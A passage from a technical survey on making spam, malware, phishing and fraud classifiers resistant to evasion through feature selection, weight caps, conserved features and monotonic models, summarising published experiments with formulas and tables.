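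In the PDF test, the method mainly selected keywords that were more common in malicious files than in harmless ones. The simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove them. If a keyword typically appears five times in malicious files and once in harmless ones, the attacker can't make a malicious file look normal by adding more copies. If a keyword appears four times in harmless files and never in malicious ones, the attacker only has to add four copies. The method favored the first kind of keyword because classifiers that relied on such keywords were harder to evade, even though it had no explicit rule to select them.

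### Cheaper estimates of evasion cost

Simulating attacks at every step takes a lot of computing. To build sets of 1 to 499 words out of 500, forward selection tests 125,249 candidate sets. Each repetition had roughly 1,250 spam messages in its training data. If the algorithm attacks each message once per candidate set, one repetition requires about 157 million simulated attacks. The PDF test involved only 6,554 candidate sets, but each attack took more computing because the boundary was curved.

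Zhang and colleagues point out that feature selection often happens before a classifier goes into use, so a long running time may not matter. This argument is more convincing for a detector that keeps the same features for years than for a spam filter that needs new words whenever spammers change theirs.

Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers and found almost no correlation between how evenly a classifier spreads its weight over features and how hard it is to evade. Evenness can be measured without running attacks, and earlier researchers had expected classifiers with more even weights to be harder to evade. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the measure fails because it is calculated from the weights alone, without the data. For example, a filter might spread its weight evenly over 100 words, but if most spam contains barely enough of them to cross the threshold, changing one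 word will often evade it.

Wu and Li (2018), in *Adversarial mRMR against Evasion Attacks*, developed a filter method of feature selection by adding robustness under attack to the criteria of minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), a standard method that prefers features closely related to the category but not to each other. They compared their method with ordinary mRMR, ordinary wrapper selection and Zhang and colleagues' method on spam and PDF malware, assuming an attacker with full knowledge. They report better performance under attack, similar accuracy on clean data and less computing time.

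mRMR penalises redundancy, but redundancy can make a classifier harder to evade, so the added robustness criterion has to make up for this. A filter method also can't account for how the finished classifier will weight the selected features. For example, Lowd and Meek's two spam filters used the same words but differed greatly in how many changes an attacker needed to evade them.

Based on the PDF results, Zhang and colleagues also propose preferring features with low values in harmless inputs when attackers can only raise feature values. A designer could calculate this from the training data without training or attacking a classifier, but the paper leaves testing the idea to future work.

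A newer method replaces simulated attacks with random noise. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, start with a trained classifier and give each feature j the score

resilience(j) = I(j) + 1 − N(j)

I(j) is the fall in accuracy when the feature's values are shuffled among the examples, as a share of the total fall over all features. N(j) is the change in accuracy when a little random noise is added to the feature, again as a share of the total. The score is therefore high for features that matter a lot to the classifier but whose exact values matter little. A feature with the same share of both totals scores 1, however important it is.

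This takes much less computation than attacking every candidate set, but the score does not account for how hard a change is for an attacker, so it can favour a word that a spammer can add with no effort.

Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues used the score to choose features for an ensemble and tested it on 600 artificial examples with ten features. Their attack sends repeated queries to find the classifier's boundary.

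| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single support vector machine | 94.2% | 100% |
| Ensemble without the feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% |
| Full ensemble | 96.5% | 32.5% |

Feature selection accounted for part of the improvement, but a designer can't assume the same gain on real email or malware. The researchers acknowledge the limits of artificial data, and they did not compare their ensemble with other defences designed to withstand attacks.

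The shuffling test may be useful by itself. Meymani and Razavi-Far found that ranking features this way was the most consistent of four standard reduction methods at limiting classifiers' accuracy loss under attack. But they tested poisoning and an attack that shifts every feature by the same amount, and left other evasion attacks to future work.

### Letting the learner move first

Li and Vorobeychik combined feature selection and training into one optimisation problem. They treated classification as a game in which the learner chooses a classifier first and each attacker then responds to it. A good learner therefore has to anticipate the response to every set of weights it considers. For a linear classifier with weights w, the learner solves

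minimise α Σ ℓ(−w·x) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(w·F(x; w)) + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The first sum runs over the harmless training examples and the second over the malicious ones. The score w·x is the weighted sum of the features in input x, and a positive score means malicious. The function ℓ(z) = max(0, 1 − z) penalises wrong classifications and correct ones too close to the boundary. The number α sets how much false positives matter relative to missed attacks.

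After studying the classifier, the attacker sends F(x; w), which is the lowest-cost evasion the attacker can find, or the original input x if that evasion exceeds the attack budget. The last term is the LASSO penalty, which selects features during training. Its λ controls how many features the classifier keeps, unlike Zhang and colleagues' λ, which controls how much evasion cost matters.

In the earlier example of redundant words, one filter uses two words with a weight of 3 each, and the other uses six words with a weight of 1 each. Typical spam scores 6 on both, and the threshold is 3.5. Suppose the attacker can change at most two words.

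| | Two words | Six words |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty term, Σ\|wᵢ\| | 6 | 6 |
| Loss on the original spam | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker's response | Misspells one word | Sends the original |
| Score minus threshold | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Loss after the response | 1.5 | 0 |

Ordinary training with the LASSO penalty does not favor either filter, because both have the same penalty and no loss on unaltered spam. When the calculation includes the attacker's response, the six-word filter is clearly better. It would still be better if the attacker could change only one word, but an attacker who could change three would evade both filters.

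This problem is hard to solve because the attacker's best response changes with the weights. Li and Vorobeychik expressed it as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, these variables record which attack each attacker picks. The full program would need separate constraints for every malicious example and every possible attack, so they used two shortcuts:

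- **Fewer attackers.** They grouped similar malicious examples into 100 clusters and used the average of each cluster to represent all its members.
- **Fewer attacks.** They started with a small set of possible attacks and solved for the best classifier. They then simulated new attacks on that classifier, added them to the set and solved again, stopping when they found no new attacks.

With 80 to 100 clusters, the error rate was already close to the lowest achieved, and the method ran much faster than with more clusters.

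They tested the method on the Enron, Ling-spam and internet advertisement datasets. Under attack, it made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine and two versions of an earlier game-based method. It also kept more features when the attacker was allowed more queries. This fits their earlier finding that classifiers need more features under attack than without one, but here the optimisation set the number automatically. The attackers in the main comparison were allowed only 5 or 10 queries, whereas Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers used thousands.

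Li and Vorobeychik also tried a much simpler method that replaces each group of interchangeable features with a single feature. For example, the filter checks whether the message contains either "cash" or "money", so swapping one for the other has no effect. This method often did better than the earlier game-based method on Enron, but it did relatively poorly on Ling-spam. It protects only against substitutions the designer has thought of.

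In their 2018 study, Li and Vorobeychik compared the optimisation with their retraining defence, which repeatedly adds simulated evasions to the training data. Retraining did nearly as well and handled large problems much better. It also works with any classifier, whereas the optimisation requires a linear one. They proved that if retraining settles on a stable classifier, it has minimised an upper limit on the training loss under attack. This limit holds provided the attacker behaves as the simulation assumes.

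The table compares what the four main methods require.

| Method | Work involved | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' wrapper | Train and attack a classifier for every candidate set | The simulated attack, its costs and λ |
| Wu and Li's filter | Score features without training a classifier | How well the scores predict the finished classifier's resilience |
| Li and Vorobeychik's optimisation | Solve a large problem again after each round of new attacks | The simulated attack, its budgets and the clusters |
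| Li and Vorobeychik's retraining | Train and attack one classifier per round, usually for 5 to 20 rounds | The simulated attack |

Retraining is the easiest of these to apply to an existing detector, but it selects features only if the underlying training algorithm does. A designer who needs a small set of features could combine retraining with the LASSO penalty or run a separate selection method first.

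### When the simulated attack is wrong

A selection method that uses simulated attacks can choose the wrong features if it assigns the wrong costs to the attacker's changes. Suppose a spammer has to misspell four words to evade one filter and add six ordinary words to evade another. If every change costs 1 unit, the second filter looks harder to evade, because it takes 6 units rather than 4. But if a misspelling costs 3 units because it puts customers off, and an added word costs 0.5, the first filter costs 12 units to evade and the second costs 3.

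Zhang and colleagues gave every changed word the same cost both when selecting features and when testing the result. Their spam experiment therefore shows that the method works when the designer has the right costs, but not how much of the benefit would remain if the costs were wrong. Li and Vorobeychik's later tests are more reassuring because the real attacker differed from the simulated one, but they are more about training classifiers than choosing features.

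Giving up accuracy may also achieve nothing if attackers still have a low-cost way to evade the classifier. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* tested this on 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features. It assigned a cost of 1 or 2 units to simple changes to a page, and 4 or 8 units to changes to infrastructure, such as a domain's age. For each detected phishing site, the researchers searched for the lowest-cost set of changes that would evade the classifier, up to a total of 18 units. The table shows their results for XGBoost, a popular program for training boosted trees.

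| Features | Clean accuracy | Median evasion cost | Sites that could not evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 96.5% | 2 | 0% |
| Eight, mostly infrastructure | 90.4% | 2 | 0% |
| The same eight, if attackers cannot make infrastructure look fully legitimate | 90.4% | 2 | 19% |

With the original costs, the smaller set lost six points of accuracy without raising the median evasion cost. Almost every evasion began with the site's security certificate, the only feature left in the set that was cheap to change. Judged by accuracy and median cost, the full set would be the better choice at any value of λ.

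The median in the last row covers only sites that could evade, so it leaves out the detector's benefit from the 19% that couldn't. Including those sites would make Zhang and colleagues' average infinite, because an impossible evasion has an infinite cost. A designer would have to cap the cost, for example at the attack budget, before using it in the formula.

The comparison also depends on the cost assigned to changing the certificate. The researchers had treated this as a cheap change because certificates are available for free. When they raised its cost to that of a moderately difficult change, the median evasion cost of another boosted-tree classifier rose from 2 to 3 with the eight features. It stayed at 2 with all 30 features because attackers could cheaply change others instead.

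## Keeping cheap features but limiting their influence

Removing a feature also loses the information it provides about attackers who don't bother to change it. A designer can instead keep the feature and limit how much it can change the suspicion score. In a classifier that adds up weighted features, the weights set this limit. If every weight in a spam filter is between −1 and 1, a spammer who has to lower a message's score by 3.5 needs to change at least four words.

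### Training for the loss of the most useful features

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) designed a classifier for the worst case in which an adversary deletes K features from every input. Deleting a feature means setting it to zero, as happens in a spam filter when a spammer misspells a word. The adversary knows the classifier's weights and can delete different features from each input.

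Let y be +1 for a spam message and −1 for a legitimate one, and let t be the threshold. The margin of a message is

margin = y (Σ wᵢxᵢ − t)

The margin is positive if the filter is right, and it grows as the score moves away from the threshold. An ordinary support vector machine uses the loss max(0, 1 − margin), as in Li and Vorobeychik's method. Feature i contributes y wᵢxᵢ to the margin, and deleting the feature removes exactly that amount. The most damaging attack therefore deletes the features with the K largest contributions. If s is the sum of those contributions, then

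worst-case loss = max(0, 1 − margin + s)

The table shows this for an invented spam message that contains five words from the vocabulary, with a threshold of 1.5 and K = 2.

| | Concentrated filter | Even filter |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of the five words | 2.6, 1.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Margin | 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 | 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 |
| Ordinary loss | 0 | 0 |
| Two largest contributions, s | 4.4 | 2 |
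| Margin after deletion | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| Worst-case loss | 1.9 | 0 |

Both filters have the same ordinary loss, but two misspellings get the message past only the first. Support vector machines also penalise large weights, which spreads the weight to some extent. Unlike the worst-case loss, that penalty does not depend on which words occur together in a message.

Training with this loss is awkward because the K largest contributions change whenever the weights change. Globerson and Roweis solved this by rewriting s as the smallest possible value of Kz + Σvᵢ, where no vᵢ is negative and z + vᵢ is at least as large as the contribution of feature i. For the concentrated filter, the best choice is z = 1.8 and v₁ = 0.8, with every other vᵢ at zero, which gives 2 × 1.8 + 0.8 = 4.4 as before. Training is also a minimisation, so a computer can solve the two as one problem. But with 1,000 examples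 and 1,000 features, the combined problem has about a million variables, compared with about 2,000 for an ordinary support vector machine.

Globerson and Roweis tested the method on two spam collections, training each classifier on only 50 messages. On SpamBase, a public set of 4,601 emails with 57 features, the new method made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine even when no features were deleted, perhaps because the ordinary one overfitted such a small training set. On 5,000 emails from one researcher's mailbox, with 185 features, the new method did better with up to 20 features deleted. With more deletions, both classifiers were wrong about 40% of the time, no better than a program that labels every email legitimate.

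They also trained classifiers to tell apart 12 pairs of similar handwritten digits, then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in each test image. As they deleted more pixels, the new method's error rate rose more slowly than the ordinary method's. The new method guarded against an imagined adversary that could make a five look like a three by deleting 50 pixels.

These results are weak evidence about real attackers, because the tests deleted features at random. For fours and sevens with 50 random deletions, the best K was only 25. The researchers also chose K using data with the same number of deletions as the test, but a defender would not know that number in advance. The model lets the adversary delete words but not add them, so it does not cover padding. It also guards against deletions from legitimate messages, which no spammer would make, and this may reduce accuracy somewhat.

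*Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) reports a harder test, in which an adversary deletes the most valuable features first. The method assigns each feature a value, assumes a limit on the total value the adversary can delete, and caps the size of every weight. On spam and handwritten digits, it made fewer errors under this attack than an ordinary support vector machine.

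Dekel and Shamir showed why with an artificial dataset of 1,000 examples. They gave each example 20 ordinary features, mislabeled 20% of the examples, and then added two features that were exact copies of the label. Both classifiers were still perfect when one copy was deleted. When both copies were deleted, the ordinary classifier's error rate rose to 47.7%, close to guessing, because it had put almost all its weight on them. The capped classifier's error rate was 22%, and the lowest possible rate was 20%.

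If a feature's value measures the effort an attacker needs to delete it, the limit on total value is a limit on the attacker's total effort. In most of their tests, however, Dekel and Shamir gave higher values to more informative features, so the adversary could delete fewer of them, even though a spammer can misspell an informative word as easily as any other.

### Weight evenness

A simpler approach is to spread the weight evenly over the features and ignore the particular inputs. Researchers have measured this with a quantity called weight evenness, which Zhang and colleagues write as

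E = 2 / (d − 1) × [d − Σₖ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍ₖ₎|) / (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍d₎|)]

Here d is the number of features, w₍₁₎ is the weight with the largest absolute value, w₍₂₎ is the next largest, and so on. The fraction is the top k features' share of the total weight, and the sum adds this share for every k from 1 to d. If one feature has all the weight, every share is 1 and E is 0. If all the weights are equal in size, E is 1.

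For the concentrated filter above, the shares are 0.52, 0.88, 0.94, 0.98 and 1, which add up to 4.32. Its evenness is therefore 2/4 × (5 − 4.32) = 0.34, compared with 1 for the even filter.

Besides being quick to calculate, the measure fits the intuition that an attacker who finds no single decisive feature has to change many.

### Capping the weights of an Android malware detector

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, tested this intuition on Drebin, a detector for malicious Android apps. Drebin's features record whether an app contains certain items, such as a permission, a call to a system function or a network address. A support vector machine adds up the weights of the items present. The researchers trained it as usual but kept every weight between a lower and an upper limit.

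The number of changes an attacker needs is at least the required fall in the score divided by the largest absolute weight. In the study, the largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary classifier and 0.5 in the capped one. If the score has to fall by 5, the attacker needs at least two changes to evade the ordinary classifier and at least ten to evade the capped one.

The data included 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. Together, the apps had more than a million features, and Demontis and colleagues kept the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between the two categories. They chose the limits by cross-validation, using a score that combines performance without an attack and detection under a simulated one, much like Zhang and colleagues' formula for selecting features.

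With false positives fixed at 1%, the capped classifier detected only slightly less malware than the ordinary one without an attack. An attacker with full knowledge had to change two features to reduce the ordinary classifier's detection rate to 60%, and 15 to reduce the capped classifier's rate to the same level. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, although these figures give a factor of 7.5.

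Some of the gain may arise because the limits discourage attackers from adding harmless features. The limits chosen by cross-validation were tighter for features that point to a harmless app than for features that point to malware, so the simulated attacker mostly removed suspicious features instead of adding harmless ones. Removing features is harder in a real app, because malware stops working if it loses a permission it needs, while an unused extra permission does no damage.

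Demontis and colleagues also tested dropping features. They trained a capped classifier only on features from the app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, because attackers can hardly remove these. It detected significantly less malware on unaltered apps than the version trained on all feature types.

Demontis and colleagues themselves call the capped classifier's performance against well-informed attackers unsatisfying. After enough changes, a malicious app's feature list looks almost exactly like a harmless one's, and then no set of weights can separate the two. The researchers also counted changes to feature lists, assuming that many changes are hard to make in a working app. But Pierazzi and colleagues showed that a single block of copied code can change many features at once, so changing 15 features may take much less than 15 times the work of changing one.

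Capping spreads weight over many redundant features, so the classifier needs a long list of them. This also makes it slower and makes it harder for an analyst to see why it flagged an app.

### Why evenness is a poor guide

The Drebin result seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding from the previous section. They found that, across spam classifiers trained on 200 emails each, how evenly a classifier's weights were spread was almost uncorrelated with how hard it was to evade.

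The two filters from the earlier example show how this can happen. The table gives how many words a spammer must misspell in each message to bring its score below the threshold of 1.5.

| The message contains | Concentrated filter (evenness 0.34) | Even filter (evenness 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All five words | 2 | 4 |
| Only the first two words | 2 | 1 |

The even filter is harder to evade if spam usually contains all five words. It is easier to evade with the short message, because that message's score of 2 is barely above the threshold. If two out of three spam messages are short, an attacker must change an average of 2 words to evade either filter, even though one filter is far more even than the other.

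A designer therefore shouldn't choose between classifiers by evenness alone. Globerson and Roweis's loss is a better guide because it depends on what each message contains. With K = 1, the short message has a worst-case loss of 1.5 under the even filter and 0.7 under the concentrated one, so the loss correctly ranks the concentrated filter as better for that message.

Caps on the weights can still help, as they did for Drebin. Demontis and colleagues simulated attacks to choose the limits and test the result, rather than judging the caps by evenness. Their caps also changed the weights a great deal, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared classifiers whose evenness differed only by chance during training. If those differences were small, other influences could easily have hidden any effect.

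### Limits set by price

Demontis and colleagues did not vary the limits according to how hard each feature is to change, because they considered that difficult to judge. They suggest that a designer who does know could allow larger weights for the harder features. Kireev and colleagues do something similar by putting a price in dollars on each change. For payment fraud, they used these estimates:

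| Change | Price |
|---|---|
| Device type | $0.10 |
| Email domain | $0.20 |
| Type of payment card | $20 |

Special software can disguise the device, and registering a new email address takes a little more effort. The price of a card comes from illicit online markets.

Their defence is adversarial training in which the changes to each training example x must fit within a budget of ε dollars:

minimise Σ max ℓ(x′), where the maximum is over all x′ with c(x, x′) ≤ ε

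Here ℓ(x′) is the classifier's loss on the changed example, and c(x, x′) is the total price of the changes. With a budget of $10, an attacker can change the device and the email domain but not the card, so the classifier learns to rely less on the device and email domain and can keep using the card. With a budget of $30, the attacker can afford all three changes, which cost $20.30 together, so the classifier gains little from using any of the three features.

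Searching for real attacks takes thousands of queries per example, which is too slow for training, so Kireev and colleagues allow partial changes at a proportional price. With a $10 budget, for example, training may include a payment made with a card halfway between two types. No attacker can do this, so training covers some attacks that the classifier will never face. This is cautious, but probably reduces accuracy somewhat.

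A defence like this is worthwhile only if it is more accurate than removing the changeable features, which already blocks every attack in the threat model. Kireev and colleagues tested removal by setting these features to zero in both training and testing.

| Task | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy after removal | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
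| Payment fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loan applications | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

For the Twitter accounts, removing the cheap features barely hurt the classifier's performance, so the researchers did not test their defence there. For home loans, they assumed that applicants could change 28 of the 33 features, and removing those 28 left a classifier only slightly better than guessing.

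Without a defence, the simulated attacker could make one neural network misclassify almost every payment, at an average profit of $125. After the network was trained to withstand a given attack budget, the attacker made a profit only by spending more than that budget. But training for a $30 budget reduced the fraud detector's accuracy so much that removing the features was the better choice, as expected from their prices.

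Kireev and colleagues also trained classifiers with a different attacker budget for each input, based on what the attacker stands to gain. One loan classifier, trained to resist only attacks that would earn at least $1 million, reduced the attacker's success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. Because the training protected only a few valuable applications, the classifier could use the cheap features freely for the rest.

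All of this depends on the estimates. If the defender trains for a budget of $10 and the attacker has $1,000, the attacker still makes a large profit. Kireev and colleagues call the need to estimate prices, budgets and gains the main limitation of their work. (A later section covers decision trees trained with similar cost estimates.)

### Measuring the prices in Kenya

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment that measured how people respond to a decision rule. Some lenders in Kenya decide who gets a loan by analysing how applicants use their phones. An applicant who knows this can change how they use the phone, and some changes take more effort than others.

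The researchers built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to the results. In a test modelled on such loans, participants earned a reward if the app classified them as having a high income. The researchers estimated what it costs people to change each kind of behaviour and used these costs to build a decision rule. The rule fits the original data less well than an ordinary one because it is designed to be accurate after people respond to it. In the experiment, rules of this kind performed substantially better than standard machine learning.

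*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) reports that when participants could see the rule's weights, they tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by very different amounts. When they could not see the weights, they often changed it in the wrong direction. A single estimate of how hard each feature is to change therefore describes the average person at best. It also matters whether the attacker knows the rule, as it did for Lowd and Meek's spammers.

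Such an experiment would be hard to repeat in security because malware authors, unlike the ordinary phone users in Kenya who agreed to take part, have no reason to reveal what a change costs them. Market prices like those Kireev and colleagues used may be the closest substitute.

### Committing to use less of the data

The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik have shown in theory that a designer who can commit to a rule in advance should underuse data that people can manipulate.

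Suppose a lender uses one feature to estimate a trait, such as income. If nobody manipulates the feature, it equals the trait, and the best weight is 1. Once the rule is public, each person raises the feature by the weight times their own skill at manipulation, because a larger weight makes the effort more rewarding. Suppose also that the trait and the skill are independent, that each has a variance of 1, and that the lender corrects for the average shift. With a weight of β, the average squared error is then

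(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the information lost by giving the feature too little weight. The second is the noise that manipulation adds.

| How the lender sets the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feature | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fits it to data from before the rule | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keeps refitting it to new data until it settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Chooses it in advance, allowing for the response | 0.59 | 0.29 |

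Using the feature at full weight is no better than ignoring it. Refitting helps a lot, but the best weight is even lower than the refitted one, because a smaller weight also leads people to manipulate the feature less.

This last improvement lasts only if the lender keeps the weight at 0.59 as new data comes in. At that weight, people manipulate so little that refitting to the new data would give a weight of 0.74. Adopting that weight would prompt more manipulation, and further refitting would bring the weight to 0.68. Spam filters and malware detectors that retrain automatically on recent data have the same problem. When attackers stop faking a feature because it has little influence, retraining can restore its influence and make it worth faking again.

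### Merging rare values

A designer can also limit the effect of a change by altering the features instead of the weights. *Density Boosts Everything* (Tian, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests this on malware detectors, starting from the problem of rare values. During training, a classifier can give a rare value a very large weight at almost no risk, because few training examples contain it, and an attacker can then exploit that weight.

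A likely example from the Drebin study is a permission to use account credentials. Only 0.05% of malicious apps asked for it, but the simulated attack on the ordinary classifier often added it. Tian and colleagues found another example in EMBER, the public set of Windows malware features, which includes the number of references each program makes to the system registry. Programs with more than 1,607 references were very likely to pass as harmless.

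Their method reshapes the features in three steps:

1. Move extreme values of each feature back to a set limit. If at least the middle half of all programs have the same value, replace the feature with a yes-or-no feature that records whether a program differs from the most common value.
2. Divide the remaining values into 100 ranges and merge rare ranges with their neighbours, until each contains at least 8% of programs or only two are left.
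3. Where a feature still has rare values, combine them with rare values of another feature that seldom occur in the same programs.

The first technique merges ranges of feature values, and it reduced EMBER's 2,381 features to 1,239. If one merged range covers 5 to 20 imported functions, an attacker who adds three functions to a program that already imports ten does not change the classifier's input. A second technique, density boosting, puts rare values into random features of the training examples without changing their labels, so the classifier learns not to rely on those values.

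The changes slightly improved clean performance, raising a neural network's F1-score from 0.993 to 0.995. The network also held up better on newer programs collected over 16 months. The results against evasion were mixed. The table gives the share of malware that evaded detection in attacks that repeatedly edit a real program and query the detector.

| Attack | Original features | Reshaped features with density boosting |
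|---|---|---|
| Varied edits, limited to 6,000 queries in total | 100% | 37% |
| Varied edits, with an extra defence | 97% | 81% |
| Adding content from harmless programs, with an extra defence | 87% | 26% |

The extra defence combines adversarial training with a second detector that looks for signs of alteration. Without it, adding harmless content succeeded more than 60% of the time against every classifier in the study. The 37% in the first row also depends heavily on the query limit, because the attack uses results from one program to choose edits for the next. With more queries, its success rate exceeded 90% against most classifiers.

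Tian and colleagues say their method protects only marginally against evasion unless a designer combines it with another defence. On Android apps, it did not protect against a persistent attacker. When the attacker could imitate 30 different harmless apps, 96% of malware evaded the network that used reshaped features and density boosting, compared with 84% for an ordinary support vector machine.

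The method probably has so little effect here because it deals with rare values, while an attacker who copies from harmless software mostly adds common ones. Ignoring common values would remove much of the information the classifier uses to recognise harmless programs.

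## Using features the attacker must keep or can only increase

Capping weights and merging rare values did little to stop attackers who copy common content from harmless software. But these attackers must still keep the parts of their malware that do the damage. Features that record those parts are called conserved features, because changing them breaks the malicious function. Many other features, like the PDF keyword counts described earlier, can rise but not easily fall. The strict method for network detectors drops every changeable feature, but a designer can keep some of them by building both restrictions into the classifier.

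### Finding conserved features in PDF malware

A PDF file is a tree of objects, such as pages, images and scripts. Some detectors use the presence or absence of each path through this tree as a feature. The path /OpenAction/JS, for example, leads to a script that runs when someone opens the file. An attacker who relies on that script has to keep the path but can change most others.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, found such features automatically, starting from 40 malicious files:

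1. Delete one object from a file and open the result in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a file does. If the file still behaves maliciously, the object's path is not conserved.
2. If the malicious behaviour stops, put an object from a harmless file in the deleted object's place and test again. If the malicious behaviour returns, the path is not conserved. Otherwise it is.
3. Combine the results for all 40 files. Drop a path if it was not conserved in at least three times as many files as it was conserved in.

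Only 8 of the 6,087 features used by a detector called SL2013 were conserved. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths with similar meanings, and only 7 of its 961 features were conserved.

Ordinary feature selection would not have found the conserved features. The path /Pages is conserved, for example, but harmless files have pages too. A missing author name may be a good sign of malware, but only because attackers didn't bother to fill it in. When Tong and colleagues used the LASSO penalty to choose eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved. The method had to keep 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones.

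A classifier that used only the eight LASSO features had an AUC above 99%, but attackers could easily evade it. A classifier that used only the eight conserved features withstood every attack in the same test, as expected, since the attacks couldn't change those features. Its AUC was just under 95%, and it did relatively poorly at the low false positive rates a real detector needs.

### Holding conserved features fixed during training

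Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and used the conserved ones to make simulated attacks more realistic. They retrained each classifier repeatedly on simulated evasions, as in Li and Vorobeychik's retraining defence. The simulated attacker solves

minimise f(x′) + λ c(x′, x) over all x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every conserved feature i

Here f is the suspicion score, c is the number of changed features, and λ is how much the attacker minds making changes. Without the condition on conserved features, the simulated attacker can evade the classifier by switching off the feature for the malicious script. The changed features describe a harmless file, but the training data labels it malicious. The classifier learns to resist attacks that could never happen, and may start flagging harmless files that resemble them.

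To test the classifiers on real files, Tong and colleagues used EvadeML, an attack that Xu and colleagues published in 2016. EvadeML inserts, deletes and swaps objects at random and checks in a sandbox whether each variant is still malicious. It then builds the next round from the most promising variants, with 48 variants per round and up to 20 rounds. The table shows the share of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to find a working evasion.

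| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16% | 2% |
| Simulated attacks on feature lists | 60% | 70% |
| The same, with conserved features held fixed | 87% | 100% |
| Real files altered by EvadeML | 96% | 99% |

Holding a few features fixed removed most of the difference between simulated and real attacks. For SL2013, adding training examples that combined the features of a malicious file and a harmless one raised the figure from 87% to 94%. AUC on unaltered files stayed at about 99.9%. Training on real altered files did slightly better on SL2013, but it took about six days with only 40 malicious files.

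Tong and colleagues also tried guessing from the training data how hard each feature is to change. They set the penalty for changing a feature that was relatively more common in malware at ten times the penalty for changing any other. SL2013 then withstood EvadeML for only 10% of files, worse than with no defence. How often a feature occurs in malware is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to change.

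The benefit of conserved features also depended on the detector. PDFRate uses features of a file's content, such as keyword counts, instead of its structure. Retraining it on ordinary simulated attacks was enough to make it withstand EvadeML for all 100 files, although it then detected noticeably less malware at low false positive rates. A version that recorded only whether each count was above zero withstood EvadeML without retraining. Retraining this version with conserved features held fixed still helped, because detection on unaltered files stayed higher than with ordinary simulated attacks.

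### Whether training on real attacks carries over

Training a classifier on real altered files can prepare it for only one attack. Tong and colleagues also tested their detectors against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to generate evasive feature lists. The detectors trained on EvadeML's files were vulnerable to it, but those trained on simulated attacks with conserved features held fixed were not.

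*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) examines the same problem for Android apps. The researchers trained more than 1,000 models, varying the data, features, type of classifier and attack used in training. Two of the attacks produce changes that an attacker could make in a working app. PK-Greedy uses knowledge of the classifier to pick the most effective changes, while EvadeDroid relies on queries, without inside knowledge. The other two, PGD and JSMA, edit feature lists without checking whether a real app could have the resulting features.

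The table shows results for a neural network with Drebin's features. Each figure is the gain in robust accuracy from adversarial training, or how much better the network classifies altered malware with that training than without it.

| Attack used in training | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|
| PK-Greedy | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| JSMA | 59.3% | 48.4% |

Training on PK-Greedy gave almost no protection against EvadeDroid, even though both attacks are realistic. Training on JSMA, which makes unrealistic changes, protected against both. Drebin has very many features, most of them absent from any given app, so one realistic attack may cover only a small part of what another could exploit.

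The result was different with RAMDA, a much smaller set of hand-picked features that includes permissions and sensitive system calls. Neural networks and decision trees trained on EvadeDroid with these features held up well against both realistic attacks. A linear support vector machine trained the same way gained 31.7% against PK-Greedy with RAMDA, but only 0.5% with Drebin. Bostani and colleagues found that training carried over best when it altered the same features that the later attack used.

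Training on realistic attacks had a clearer advantage on unaltered apps, at least for simple classifiers. The linear classifier's F1-score with RAMDA was 71.3% without adversarial training, 70.9% after training on PK-Greedy and 51.8% after training on PGD. Neural networks lost little or nothing from training on either kind of attack. Bostani and colleagues suggest that unrealistic examples push the boundary between the categories into places where no working malware could be, much like the simulated PDF files without a script.

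Training on realistic attacks is also slow. PGD and JSMA take less than a tenth of a second per example, whereas the realistic attacks take over 200 seconds. Bostani and colleagues cut this to about one second by calculating the effects of real changes in advance, but training a neural network could still take 15 hours for one pass through the data. Holding conserved features fixed is a faster way to add some realism, although Bostani and colleagues did not test it.

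### Why raising features cannot help the attacker

Training against simulated attacks makes evasion harder but cannot rule it out. A guarantee is possible if the attacker's changes can only raise features and the classifier is monotonic, which means its suspicion score never falls when a feature value rises. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer et al., 2018) applied this idea to Windows malware, using boosted trees with a monotonic score.

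To prove this, let x be the feature list of a malicious file that the classifier detects, so its score f(x) is at least the threshold t. The attacker makes any number of changes, which turn x into x′.

1. No single change lowers a feature, so no sequence of changes does. Every x′ᵢ is therefore at least xᵢ.
2. The classifier is monotonic, so f(x′) ≥ f(x).
3. Since f(x) ≥ t, it follows that f(x′) ≥ t, and the classifier still detects the file.

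The proof does not mention an attack budget, so it holds however many changes the attacker makes. It also holds for a white-box attacker.

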